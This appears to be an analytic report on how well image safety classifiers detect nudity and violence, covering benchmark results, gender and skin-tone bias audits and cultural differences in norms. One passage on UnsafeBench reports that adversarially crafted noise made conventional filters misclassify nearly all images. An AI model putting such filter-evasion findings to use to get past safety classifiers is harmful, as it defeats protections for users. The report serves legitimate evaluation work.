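Two filters with the same accuracy on a balanced set can also perform very differently on the web. The illustrative filter gets 96.5% of a balanced set right, and so does a second filter with a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 5%. On a billion images with a base rate of 3%, the second filter would miss 600,000 explicit images, compared with 1.5 million for the illustrative filter, but it would wrongly flag 48.5 million harmless ones, compared with 19.4 million. Which is better depends on whether the builder cares more about removing explicit images or keeping harmless ones.

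All of this assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same outside the test, and they usually won't. A test set that contrasts pornography with neutral pictures leaves out many of the images that confuse classifiers, such as the swimwear catalogs, medical diagrams, nude paintings, baby photos and blurry thumbnails in a web crawl. The more of these a dataset contains, the higher the false positive rate is likely to be. Recall can also drop if the explicit images on the web are smaller, older or less obvious than those in the test.

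A classifier that makes no errors on a small test set can still make many on a large dataset. In the 2024 evaluation, OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the 400 normal photos, but its true false positive rate could still be about 0.75%, or more than 7 million wrong flags in a billion images.

### Why vendors' accuracy claims cannot be compared

Vendors that test their own classifiers choose the test images, definitions and thresholds. Imagga, which sells an adult-content classifier, tested its model against those of Google, Amazon and Clarifai. It reports 98% recall for explicit images and an overall accuracy of 92.45%, which it describes as up to 26% better than its competitors. It says the test set has 2,904 images, but its counts for the three categories (1,104 explicit, 952 suggestive and 765 safe) add up to 2,821.

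Imagga chose mostly difficult images, such as people in close contact or with ambiguous body language. This makes the test more demanding, but the results are a poor guide to performance on the mix of images in a web crawl. The company left out cartoons and drawings, and it used its own definitions, under which a bare male chest or a lot of bare leg makes an image suggestive.

The scoring put Google at a particular disadvantage. Imagga counted an image as explicit if Google graded it POSSIBLE or higher. It also stated that Google has no category for suggestive images, ignoring Google's racy category, so Google could not get any of the 952 suggestive images right. Even if Google had classified every other image correctly, its overall accuracy would have been 66%, about 26 points below Imagga's. On explicit images alone, Google tied with Imagga for the highest recall.

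An outside test by Bao and colleagues supports one of Imagga's figures but not the other. They measured a recall of 98.4%, in line with the company's own number, but an accuracy of only 82.9%. A third of the images that Imagga flagged were harmless, even though half of the test set was pornographic. Yahoo's old open classifier did better on both measures. Imagga's own test and this one may have used different versions of the model, and they certainly used different images and categories.

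Another vendor, Valossa, drew up its own list of what counts as inappropriate, which distinguishes, for example, a knife in a kitchen from a knife used as a threat. It then tested Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM against that list. Such a test favors a vendor that designs its product around the same distinctions, and competitors lose points for following their own definitions.

The choice of test set can matter more than the choice of model. In *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification*, Akyon and Temizel (2023) ran LAION's safety checker, an open classifier, on three public test sets. The checker's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.79 on LSPD, 0.88 on NudeNet and 0.97 on Adult Content.

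Part of the difference comes from the number of categories. LSPD has five, including separate ones for drawings and pornographic cartoons, while Adult Content has only "safe" and "adult". Akyon and Temizel also point out that LSPD's "sexy" category includes some explicit nudity as well as bikinis and lingerie, whereas NudeNet's has no explicit nudity. The checker scored 0.62 on LSPD's "sexy" images and 0.86 on NudeNet's. A vendor with this model could truthfully advertise a score of 97% or 79%, depending on which test set it picked.

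## Is violence harder to classify than nudity?

Some classifiers do find violence harder to recognize than nudity. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested four classifiers on both kinds of image, and all four scored lower on violence than on sexual content. The mix of test images could explain the whole gap for two of them, but the other two were worse at recognizing violence.

### Why violence is hard to define

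A nudity detector such as NudeNet can look for a short list of exposed body parts. But violence is usually an event, and a photograph shows only one moment of it, which may be a threat before anyone is hurt or the aftermath when the attacker has gone. A man lying on the pavement could be a victim or just asleep.

Qu and colleagues took their categories from OpenAI's content policy for the image generator DALL·E, which defines violence as "violent acts and the suffering or humiliation of others." To apply this definition, a classifier has to identify who did what to whom, which often isn't clear from the image.

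Weapons can appear in images where nobody is being hurt, such as a photo of a revolver in a display case or of soldiers carrying rifles on parade. Amazon and Google have differed over whether a plain picture of a weapon counts as violence. Qu and colleagues list war and combat scenes as examples of violence, which would exclude the parade. But one of the outside datasets they used, a collection of "violent behavior", includes people holding knives and people jumping over walls.

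A photo of surgery could fall into Microsoft's "gory" category because it shows blood and open flesh, even though the surgeon is helping the patient. A film still may show a violent scene with fake blood. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) describes how the three researchers used Q16, an open classifier they built, to search for offensive material in OpenImages, a public research dataset. Q16 flagged zombie costumes and makeup along with real injuries.

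The same search turned up a picture of the abuse at Abu Ghraib prison, showing American soldiers posing in front of dead bodies. Human annotators had already labeled it with terms such as "person", "clothing" and "human face". Most dataset builders would want to remove it, but someone compiling an archive of news photographs might need to keep it.

Images of dead animals are also hard to classify. Qu and colleagues put animal cruelty under violence and animal suffering under a separate category for shocking content. Neither rule makes clear how an annotator should label a photo of a butcher's window or a lion eating a zebra.

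In all of these cases, a classifier could recognize everything in the picture and still not match the reference label, because the classifier and the label are based on different definitions.

### How Qu and colleagues built their benchmark

The benchmark covers 11 categories, including hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The researchers compiled 158 search terms, some from OpenAI's definitions and some suggested by a language model. With these terms, they searched LAION-5B for real images and Lexica, an online gallery, for AI-generated ones, mostly made with Stable Diffusion. They collected 12,932 images.

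Two of the researchers labeled each image as safe, unsafe or unclear, and a third stepped in when they disagreed. They dropped 2,786 unclear images, such as blurry ones, which left 10,146. Agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the classifiers' apparent errors probably reflect debatable labels. The researchers do not report agreement by category, so it is unknown whether they disagreed more about violence.

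Even the safe images came from searches for unsafe terms, so many are likely borderline. A classifier will probably wrongly flag a larger share of these than of ordinary web images.

Qu and colleagues tested eight classifiers. Five were conventional: Q16, NudeNet, LAION's NSFW detector, Stable Diffusion's safety checker and MultiHeaded, which its developers trained on 800 AI-generated images. The other three were general-purpose models that can answer questions about images: LLaVA, InstructBLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4V, which OpenAI has since replaced. The researchers gave each of these models three differently worded instructions and used the majority answer. If a model refused to answer, they counted the image as flagged.

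They scored the classifiers by F1, for which the formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. For instance, with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3, F1 is 0.45, below their average of 0.6.

The table shows the results for sexual, violent and shocking images. A dash means that the classifier does not cover the category, according to Qu and colleagues.

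| Classifier | Sexual | Violence | Shocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.847 | 0.738 | 0.839 |
| LLaVA | 0.780 | 0.550 | 0.800 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.777 | 0.615 | 0.697 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.757 | 0.426 | 0.749 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 0.785 | – | – |
| LAION's NSFW detector | 0.738 | – | – |
| NudeNet | 0.624 | – | – |
| Q16 | – | 0.648 | 0.784 |

Violence had the fifth-highest score of the 11 categories, based on the best result any classifier achieved in each. Hate was the hardest category, with a best score of 0.533, partly because classifiers missed some neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols.

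### How much of the gap is real?

The F1 scores for sexual and violent images are not directly comparable. About 65% of the images in the sexual category are unsafe, compared with 42% in the violence category, and a higher share of unsafe images raises F1 even if the classifier is no better. A filter that flagged every image would score 0.786 on the sexual category and 0.594 on violence. Only GPT-4V beat that baseline on sexual images, and an F1 of 0.78 falls just below it.

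GPT-4V could have been equally good at classifying sexual and violent images. If it caught about 88% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged about 38% of the safe ones in each category, it would get the two scores in the table. Qu and colleagues don't report these rates for sexual or violent images, but they do report that GPT-4V missed 14.4% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 42.5% of safe ones.

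InstructBLIP's two scores also fit a single pair of rates, though a much worse one, with a recall of about 89% and a false positive rate of about 73%. No single pair produces both scores for LLaVA or MultiHeaded, so each must have missed a larger share of the violent images than of the sexual ones, or wrongly flagged a larger share of the safe images in the violence category.

The scores for shocking images suggest that visible injuries are easier to detect than violent acts. All five classifiers that cover both shocking and violent images did better on the shocking ones, which include gore, mutilation and disturbing injuries. Part of the difference again comes from the share of unsafe images, which is 52% in the shocking category. That category also includes demons and obscene gestures, so its scores don't measure the detection of gore alone.

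Researchers often combine Q16 with NudeNet and count an image as unsafe if either flags it. Across the categories the two cover, this combination had an F1 of 0.665. GPT-4V did better but cost about $20 per 1,000 images at the time, or $20 million for a billion.

Qu and colleagues also trained a version of LLaVA on 80% of their images. On the remaining 20%, it scored 0.844 across all categories, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. The same three people labeled the training and test images, so part of the trained model's lead may come from learning their particular standards.

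### Why some classifiers do worse on AI-generated images

| Classifier | Violence, real | Violence, AI-generated | Sexual, real | Sexual, AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.774 | 0.712 | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| Q16 | 0.693 | 0.612 | – | – |
| InstructBLIP | 0.606 | 0.629 | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| LLaVA | 0.413 | 0.632 | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.247 | 0.533 | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | – | – | 0.833 | 0.727 |
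| LAION's NSFW detector | – | – | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | – | – | 0.650 | 0.596 |

Training data explains much of this pattern. Q16, NudeNet and LAION's detector were trained on real images and did worse on AI-generated ones, while MultiHeaded was trained on AI-generated images and did better on them. The AI-generated sexual set also has a smaller share of unsafe images than the real one, which lowers F1 somewhat. The AI-generated violence set has a larger share than the real one, so this difference cannot explain why Q16 and GPT-4V scored lower on it.

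Qu and colleagues found that many of the missed AI-generated images showed nudity or fighting in an artistic style, or were grids of several small pictures. To test whether these features caused the errors, they took real images that Q16, NudeNet or LAION's detector had caught and used Stable Diffusion to make them look more and more like oil paintings. They also arranged pictures in grids of 4, 9 and 16.

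The classifiers generally missed more images as the style became stronger and the grids became larger. But the researchers had to discard cases in which editing had changed the content, which left only 17 original images and 153 variations. The results also may not apply to newer image generators, whose pictures can look different from those in the Lexica gallery.

A second experiment added noise to the images that was too faint for people to notice. Random noise changed almost none of the conventional classifiers' correct decisions, but when one method designed the noise to fool a specific classifier, they got nearly all of the same images wrong. This is a bigger concern for websites where people try to get past the filter than for an ordinary web crawl.

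### What Q16 counts as "inappropriate"

LAION used Q16 alongside its own detector to look for unsafe images in its datasets. Q16 is named after question 16 of a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets. That question covers anything in a dataset that might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or might cause anxiety, which is a much broader category than violence.

Its training labels are moral judgments from *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*. Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018) asked online workers to find photos representing concepts such as harm, cruelty, theft, deception and rudeness. Then 2,716 American online workers and Australian students rated the 2,941 selected photos. The morality scale ran from 1 (immoral or blameworthy) to 5 (moral or praiseworthy). Individual raters agreed only fairly well, but each photo had about 35 ratings per scale, so the averages were reliable.

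Schramowski and colleagues used the 962 photos with an average below 2.5 as examples of inappropriate content and the 712 above 3.5 as counterexamples. Without retraining CLIP, they started with the embeddings of two short sentences, one for each class, and adjusted those embeddings until the immoral photos were closer to one and the moral photos closer to the other. Q16 gives a new image the label of whichever embedding is closer.

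This method correctly sorted 96.3% of the photos the researchers had held back from training. However, they had left out all photos with ratings in the middle, so the test had few borderline cases. The ratings also measured whether photos were immoral, which differs from whether they were unsafe. When Qu and colleagues ran GPT-4V on the same collection, with the moral ratings as reference labels, its F1 was only 0.532.

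To search real datasets, Schramowski and colleagues used a stricter version of Q16, with only photos rated below 1.5 as negative examples. It flagged 40,501 of the 1.33 million images in ImageNet, a widely used research dataset, or about 3%. The largest groups were gas masks (797 images), guillotines (783) and revolvers (725). It also flagged 554 images of ticks and 397 of spiders. The rest included swastikas, burning buildings, caged and dead animals, a blood-stained bathtub and some nudity.

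A dataset builder who removed everything Q16 flagged would therefore lose images of spiders as well as murder scenes. Schramowski and colleagues advise against this. They designed Q16 to find images for people to review, and they recommend using it with a separate pornography detector.

### NSFW filters that ignore violence

Many filters labeled "NSFW" check only for sexual content. Qu and colleagues found that NudeNet, LAION's detector and Stable Diffusion's safety checker do not cover violence, so a dataset filtered with any of them can still contain images of beheadings and battlefields.

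The share of images that a safety filter flags does not measure how much unsafe material there is. In *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion*, Stöckl (2022) generated 262,040 images from dictionary definitions of nouns, and Stable Diffusion's checker blocked 1.76% of them. Stöckl cites earlier research that found the checker ignores violence and gore, so this figure leaves out violent images unless the checker blocked them for another reason. It also includes some harmless images, such as those generated for "system clock".

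When a model's report mentions only an NSFW filter for its training data, as the JoyAI-Image report does, readers cannot tell whether the developers tried to remove violent images.

### Vendors disagree about gore

Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) found a difference between vendors by accident. In *Visual Affect Analysis*, they used AI models to predict how people would feel about 1,676 pictures from three collections that psychologists use to provoke emotions. Some of the pictures are explicit or gruesome, and in October 2025 two of the commercial models rejected a number of them.

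OpenAI's GPT-4.1 blocked 34 images, all of them nude or erotic. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked 88. These included sexual images, but also corpses, mutilated accident victims, flayed animal carcasses and predators eating their prey.

The two companies evidently had different policies on gore. A dataset builder who filtered by refusals would have kept pictures of mutilated bodies with GPT-4.1 and lost some wildlife photos with Gemini. But newer models from both companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) blocked none of the images, including the nudes.

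The refusals do not show which model was better at recognizing gore, because Nowicki and colleagues had no reference labels for what a model should block and so could not count misses or false positives. GPT-4.1 may well have recognized the gore it let through, since its predictions of how disgusting people would find each picture correlated with the human ratings at 0.86 to 0.95, depending on the collection (1 would be a perfect correlation).

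Qu and colleagues counted refusals as flags, so a vendor's decision to stop blocking gore could lower a model's score on their benchmark even if the model recognized violence as well as before.

Neither study tested the violence labels of commercial safe-search services, though Qu and colleagues mention Google's and Microsoft's. The independent tests of commercial services in the previous section used sexual images, apart from two violent pictures in HUMAN Protocol's test. None of this evidence provides a reliable error rate for commercial violence labels on photographs of protests, wars or other news events.

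## Are women and young people flagged more often?

Open classifiers generally flag harmless pictures of women more often than those of men, and pictures of young people more often than those of middle-aged adults. The gap varies widely. LAION's classifier flagged 18.5% of the women in one dataset and 0.7% of the men, while Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged women and men at the same rate in another. The main evidence on commercial services comes from photos that two journalists tested for the Guardian.

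### An audit of three open classifiers

Leu and colleagues tested LAION's classifier, Stable Diffusion's safety checker and a model they call NSFW-CNN, which does not use CLIP. NSFW-CNN scores images separately for porn, hentai, "sexy", drawings and neutral content. They counted an image as flagged by NSFW-CNN if its porn score was above 0.7, and by LAION's classifier if its single score was above 0.7.

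The images came from Conceptual Captions, which Google's researchers had filtered for pornography, and from MSCOCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. Both have human labels for perceived gender and skin tone. The audit used only images in which everyone had the same label. As a control, it added 11,685 images from PASS, a dataset without people.

| Images | NSFW-CNN | LAION's classifier | Stable Diffusion's safety checker |
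|---|---|---|---|
| No people (control) | 0.09% | 0.01% | 1.1% |
| Conceptual Captions, women | 1.2% | 18.5% | 5.5% |
| Conceptual Captions, men | 0.2% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| MSCOCO, women | 0.8% | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| MSCOCO, men | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

LAION's classifier flagged only one control image, so almost all its errors in this test involved people. It flagged women 28 times as often as men in Conceptual Captions and about six times as often in MSCOCO.

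Some of the paper's rates do not match its counts. It gives NSFW-CNN's control rate as 0.397%, but 10 flags in 11,685 images is 0.09%, the figure used in the table above. It lists 834 flags for LAION's classifier on Conceptual Captions, but its rates for women and men imply about 795. Even if the other 39 flagged images all showed men, the rate for men would rise only to 1.2%.

The researchers assumed that every image was harmless, so they counted every flag as an error. They found that most of the flagged pictures of women showed ordinary activities such as sports, eating or posing for a camera. A few flags may have been justified, but the gap would disappear only if nearly all of the roughly 750 flagged pictures of women were explicit.

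### Skin tone and age

The next table covers Conceptual Captions only, because MSCOCO has no age labels.

| Group | Images | NSFW-CNN | LAION's classifier | Safety checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 8,607 | 0.7% | 8.4% | 5.2% |
| Darker skin | 1,048 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Age 0–14 | 745 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Age 15–29 | 2,535 | 0.9% | 12.3% | 6.8% |
| Age 30–64 | 2,980 | 0.4% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
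| Age 65 and over | 223 | 0% | 0% | 5.8% |

All three classifiers flagged people with lighter skin more often, including in MSCOCO. The numbers for darker skin are small. For example, NSFW-CNN's rate for that group corresponds to one flagged image.

The audit did not combine the skin-tone and gender labels, so the skin-tone gap could partly be a gender gap. At the rates LAION's classifier had for women and men, a group that was only 7% female would have a rate of 1.9%. But the counts in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023), the source of the labels, imply that women make up at least 23% of the people labeled as Black. That share would predict a rate of almost 5%, so gender probably does not explain the whole difference.

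According to the paper's text, LAION's classifier flagged children most often, but the paper's table shows 1.2% for children and 12.3% for people aged 15 to 29. The safety checker did flag children most often. NSFW-CNN flagged 8 children and 23 people aged 15 to 29, too few to tell which group it flags more often. Many of the flagged children were babies who were naked or wearing only a diaper.

The age results are less certain than the gender results because the age labels are less reliable. Three workers labeled each person, and all three agreed on gender in 92.5% of cases but on age in only 48.8%. Gender could also explain part of the age pattern if more of the younger people were women.

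### What the pixel maps show

Leu and colleagues made heatmaps to find out which parts of an image led to a flag. For the two CLIP-based classifiers they used RISE, which hides random parts of an image and marks an area as important if hiding it lowers the score. For NSFW-CNN they used Grad-CAM, which calculates each area's influence from signals inside the network.

In almost every example for LAION's classifier, the map highlights the face as the area important to the classification. In one picture, a man has much more exposed skin than the woman beside him, yet the map highlights her face. NSFW-CNN's maps highlight women's faces, hands and people eating.

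The safety checker's maps highlight women's faces less often, but they also highlight sausages, bananas and the holes in donuts. Neither of the other classifiers flagged the pictures of food alone. Some of the safety checker's 17 undisclosed concepts may have embeddings close to those of suggestively shaped food.

These maps are selected examples, so they cannot show how often a face caused an error. They also cannot separate the effect of gender from the effects of makeup, facial expression or a close-up view. Hiding a face may lower the score because it removes the clearest sign that the picture contains a person. Because the published examples are all mistakes, they don't show whether the classifiers rely on faces when they correctly flag explicit images.

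### The effect on a dataset

Removing everything that LAION's classifier flags in the Conceptual Captions sample would reduce the images of women from 4,037 to about 3,289 and the images of men from 7,069 to about 7,022. The ratio of men to women would rise from 1.75 to 2.13. Women appear in 36% of the original images but would make up 94% of those removed.

The same calculation works for other datasets. If *w* is the false positive rate for women and *m* the rate for men, then

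new ratio = old ratio × (1 − *m*) / (1 − *w*)

With the safety checker's rates, the ratio in Conceptual Captions would rise only from 1.75 to 1.78. With LAION's classifier on MSCOCO, it would rise from 2.22 to 2.32. Some builders use a much stricter threshold than 0.7 on LAION's score, but the audit did not test how that changes the ratio.

Filters with other purposes can also remove images of women at a higher rate. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined a filter in DataComp that keeps images whose captions fit them well. Among about 11,000 images with a single face, Amazon's Rekognition identified 42% more male than female faces before filtering and 64% more afterward. Adding a safe-search classifier that flags women more often would widen this difference.

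### The Guardian's tests of commercial services

For the Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann ran hundreds of photos through classifiers from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They compared women and men in underwear, during exercise and in medical tests with partial nudity. They concluded that the tools rated women as more sexually suggestive than men in comparable photos, and gave these examples:

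| Photo | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical breast exam | Highest grade for racy | 82% explicitly sexual | Explicit nudity |
| Pregnant belly | Very likely racy | 90% sexually suggestive | – |
| Two women in underwear | – | 96% racy | – |
| Two men in underwear | – | 14% racy | – |

The breast exam photo came from the US National Cancer Institute. Amazon's label may follow from the company's definitions, which treat a woman's bare nipple as explicit but not a man's. A dataset builder who used that label to filter a collection of medical images would still lose the photo.

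Mauro also tested Microsoft's classifier on himself. Bare-chested and in long pants, he scored below 22% for raciness. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra, and was 99% when the bra was held next to him. This is better evidence about causes than a comparison of different people, because only the bra changed. It suggests that the classifier responded to the bra itself, which it associated with sexual images, even when nobody was wearing it. However, the test used only a handful of photos of one person.

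Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that initial results did "not suggest" a disproportionately higher rate of false positives for women. The article quotes no figures from her team. Both accounts could be accurate, because a few examples do not establish an average rate. Google replied that it was still improving SafeSearch. Amazon said that Rekognition only returns labels, which human moderators should evaluate. Dataset builders who automatically delete flagged images skip this human review.

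The Pulitzer Center's *AI Embeds Bias on Social Media* (2023) describes a quiz that accompanied the article and included the tools' ratings for comparable photos of women and men. But the investigation did not report false positive rates, so readers cannot use its results to calculate how many photos of women a commercial filter would remove from a dataset.

The scores are also old. Microsoft's public test page changed in the summer of 2021, after the journalists had contacted the company, so some of the tests date from that time. Amazon has since reorganized its labels, and Google has announced a new SafeSearch model. But a newer model may not produce fewer false "racy" labels. In HUMAN Protocol's two tests on pictures of mice, these labels were far more common the second time.

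### Skewed training images

If most of the pornography in a training set shows women, a classifier can reduce its training errors by treating feminine faces or clothes as evidence of pornography. It will then wrongly flag harmless pictures of women more often. Leu and colleagues found that many of the few men who were flagged had feminine or gender-nonconforming features, which fits this explanation.

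Comparing the two CLIP-based classifiers also suggests that training contributes to LAION's gender gap. Both use the same type of CLIP encoder, but LAION's classifier has a large gender gap and the safety checker a small one, so CLIP alone cannot explain LAION's gap. The main difference is that LAION trained its classifier on about 242,000 examples, while the safety checker needs no training. But their thresholds and the concepts they look for also differ, so the comparison does not prove that training causes the gap.

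*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that models pick up gender associations from image datasets. The researchers used software to label nearly 200 million pictured people, 42% as men and 35% as women. They then counted how often about 2,600 words, many of them social roles such as "sailor", appeared with pictures of women or men. These counts predicted roughly 60% to 70% of the variation in gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on LAION data. The study did not test safe-search classifiers, so it does not show that learned gender associations caused their errors.

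*When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) found that Stable Diffusion models cropped out or covered the genitals in 54% of male nudes but only 18% of female ones. This is a further hint that their training data contained more female nudity.

### Annotators' judgments

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, told the Guardian that straight men had probably labeled the images used to train the commercial classifiers, and that they might see a man working out as fitness but a woman working out as racy. She also suggested that the labelers may have come from more conservative cultures than the users. The vendors do not disclose who labeled the images, so outsiders cannot check either idea.

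Annotators bring different perspectives to such images. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) identified Black, East Asian and White women as groups with distinctive patterns of agreement. But the groups' written comments raised mostly similar concerns, including sexual content, so the study only weakly supports Mitchell's explanation.

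Human annotators are also unlikely to have caused the largest gap in the audit, because LAION took most of its training labels from CLIP rather than people. Human judgments could still have entered indirectly through the captions and images CLIP learned from.

### Differences in the pictures

The women and men in the test images tended to be doing different things. Garcia and colleagues report that 42.8% of the women in their Conceptual Captions sample were posing, compared with 21% of the men, while 5.1% of the women and 26.9% of the men were doing sports. A classifier that did not use gender could still flag women more often if it often misclassified posed photos as sexual.

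Images of men and women also differ in their objects and backgrounds. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to guess a person's gender from only a list of the objects in the image. It was right for 81% of the labeled Conceptual Captions images and 76% of those in MSCOCO, compared with 50% for random guessing. Using only the background, with the person blacked out, accuracy was 66% on Conceptual Captions and 61% on MSCOCO. These differences were larger in Conceptual Captions, where all three classifiers in the audit also had a larger gender gap.

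The difference in posing is still far too small to account for LAION's result. If the classifier flagged only posed pictures, and flagged them equally often for both genders, it would flag women about twice as often as men, not 28 times as often. More specific differences, such as the number of swimsuits, could explain a larger share of the gap.

For at least one classifier, women were not flagged more often than men when the pictures were matched for content. Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested an unnamed sexual-content classifier on AI-generated images at Google in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*. When the prompts did not mention gender, the classifier blocked 4.8% of feminine-looking people and 3.1% of masculine-looking ones. With matched prompts, such as "a female doctor sits in an office" and its "male" equivalent, it blocked 1.2% and 2.4%, respectively.

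This result may not apply to ordinary dataset filters. The researchers had tried to remove sexual images from the generator's training data, so most of the pictures it produced got very low scores. They set the filter to block the highest-scoring 5%, which put the threshold at only about 0.09. A classifier could treat women and men alike at that threshold but differently at 0.7.

Other tests on generated images cannot separate the classifier's bias from the generator's. In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023), a detector gave images of a "woman" an average "sexy" score of 0.26, compared with 0.10 for a "person of nonbinary gender" and less for men. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) found that two versions of Stable Diffusion showed more bare shoulders and cleavage in pictures of women, whatever trait the prompt asked for. A detector that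 responded only to exposed skin would therefore also give these pictures of women higher scores.

Skewed training data is the best-supported explanation for the gap in LAION's classifier, though differences between the pictures probably add to it. The two causes can also reinforce each other, because a model trained on web images can learn to associate posing or underwear with pornography, and both can be more common in pictures of women. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) found that two of three classifiers also wrongly flagged women significantly more often than men in paintings and other artworks, where the activities shown are different again.

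### Misses by gender and skin tone

The audit measured only false positives, partly because the researchers had ethical concerns about downloading explicit images. It is therefore unknown whether the three classifiers are less accurate for women overall or just more likely to flag any picture of a woman, explicit or not. In the second case, they would wrongly remove more harmless pictures of women but also catch more of the explicit ones.

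In that case, the explicit images left in a filtered dataset would disproportionately show men. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 explicit images of women and 10,000 of men, and the classifier catches 98% of the first group and 70% of the second. It would miss 200 explicit images of women and 3,000 of men.

The same uncertainty applies to skin tone. A low false positive rate for people with darker skin could mean that the classifier judges pictures of them more accurately, or that it gives those pictures lower scores in general and so misses more of the explicit ones.

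Comparing how often classifiers flag different groups requires a test set with enough explicit images of each group, and some test sets lack them. In *Nudity detection in AI*, the programmer Terence Eden examined 180 images that the company DataTurks had used to compare Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. All 90 nude images showed women, and he counted only about 15 with women who were not white. A service that caught all 15 could still miss up to 18% of such images, and the test could not measure how often the services catch images of naked men.

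## How do culture and artistic context affect the labels?

People in different societies disagree about what is indecent or too violent, so a label that suits one country can look wrong in another even when the classifier works as intended. A separate problem is that a classifier can make more mistakes on images from some societies, even by a standard that everyone involved accepts. Suppose a filter removes a photo of a woman in a bikini. If its definition of "racy" covers bikinis, anyone who objects disagrees with the definition, and a dataset builder can change it. If the definition allows bikinis but the filter still removes photos of them, and does so more often for photos from Brazil than for photos from Germany, its error rates are unequal, and changing the definition won't help.

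There is good evidence that norms differ between countries, but only scattered examples suggest that classifiers' error rates also differ. There appears to be no published audit of a commercial service by country.

### How much do people disagree?

Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 types of harmful post. Each person rated half of the types by naming a fine for whoever posted the content and an amount Facebook should spend on removing it. The researchers ranked the types for each country, with 1 as the most severe. The table shows the median rank of the sexual and the violent types.

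| Country | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 21.5 | 43 |
| India | 30.5 | 43 |
| Philippines | 32 | 46 |
| United States | 32 | 23 |
| Indonesia | 37.5 | 42 |
| Turkey | 37.5 | 41 |
| Brazil | 39.5 | 27 |
| Vietnam | 43.5 | 40 |

Egyptian participants considered sexual content much worse than violence, while American and Brazilian participants thought the opposite. The countries' highest and lowest ranks for adult sexual activity were 43 places apart, and those for pictures of mutilated people were 39 apart. The full rankings were still similar across countries, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.89. Participants read scenarios instead of viewing images, and the sexual category included explicit language, so the ranks are only a rough guide to how people would label pictures.

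Studies that used actual pictures found smaller differences. *Affective reactions differ between Chinese and American healthy young adults* compared students' ratings of the same 816 photos, with American data from 2001. Women's pleasantness ratings differed significantly in only one of the nine picture categories, erotic. *Nencki Affective Picture System* reports no differences between 40 Iranians and 39 Europeans who rated 170 emotional pictures, though a comparison this small could miss moderate ones. Both studies measured feelings, and someone can find a picture unpleasant without wanting it removed from a dataset.

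People also disagree within groups. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues asked 637 people to rate the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. Agreement was only 0.24 (0 is chance level), partly because the researchers had picked images that divided earlier reviewers. Members of an ethnic group agreed with each other at most 12% more than they agreed with everyone else. The groups were ethnic rather than national, but the result suggests that a separate standard for each group would resolve only a small part of the disagreement.

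Except for the comparison of Iranians and Europeans, these studies support the claim that norms differ for at least some kinds of content. None tests whether classifiers make more errors on images from some countries than from others. Rastogi and colleagues measured how often two open classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, missed images that their raters considered harmful, but did not compare countries.

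### Norms in the definitions

A classifier's written definitions can reflect norms that its users don't share. *SafeVision* (2025), which describes an image classifier, defines "sexy" to include close-ups of people kissing, as well as naked bathers in hot springs if the water is clear. A filter that followed this definition perfectly would remove such bathing photos from a Japanese travel archive.

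*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) includes a "moderate" policy that counts breastfeeding and classical nude statues as safe. The same policy treats a close-up of uncovered female nipples in a non-medical context as unsafe, so a close-up of a mother nursing could fall under both rules. There seem to be no published error rates for safe-search services on breastfeeding photos, so it is unclear how they handle such cases.

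### Image searches for women of different nationalities

The best-known evidence on nationality is *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021), for which the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW) analyzed more than 20,000 images and websites. DW searched Google Images for phrases such as "Brazilian women", covering 207 nationalities and territories, and collected the first 100 pictures for each. It then ran the pictures through Google's SafeSearch and counted those rated LIKELY or VERY_LIKELY to be racy. The share was over 40% for Brazilian and Dominican women, 5% for German women and 4% for American women. It was also higher for Thai and Ukrainian women than for American women.

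DW measured the pictures with Google's own software, so we can't tell from these figures whether the search results were biased, the labels were, or both. SafeSearch flagged 41 of the 100 pictures for "Brazilian women". All 41 might have been suggestive, or perhaps only 20 were and SafeSearch wrongly flagged another 21.

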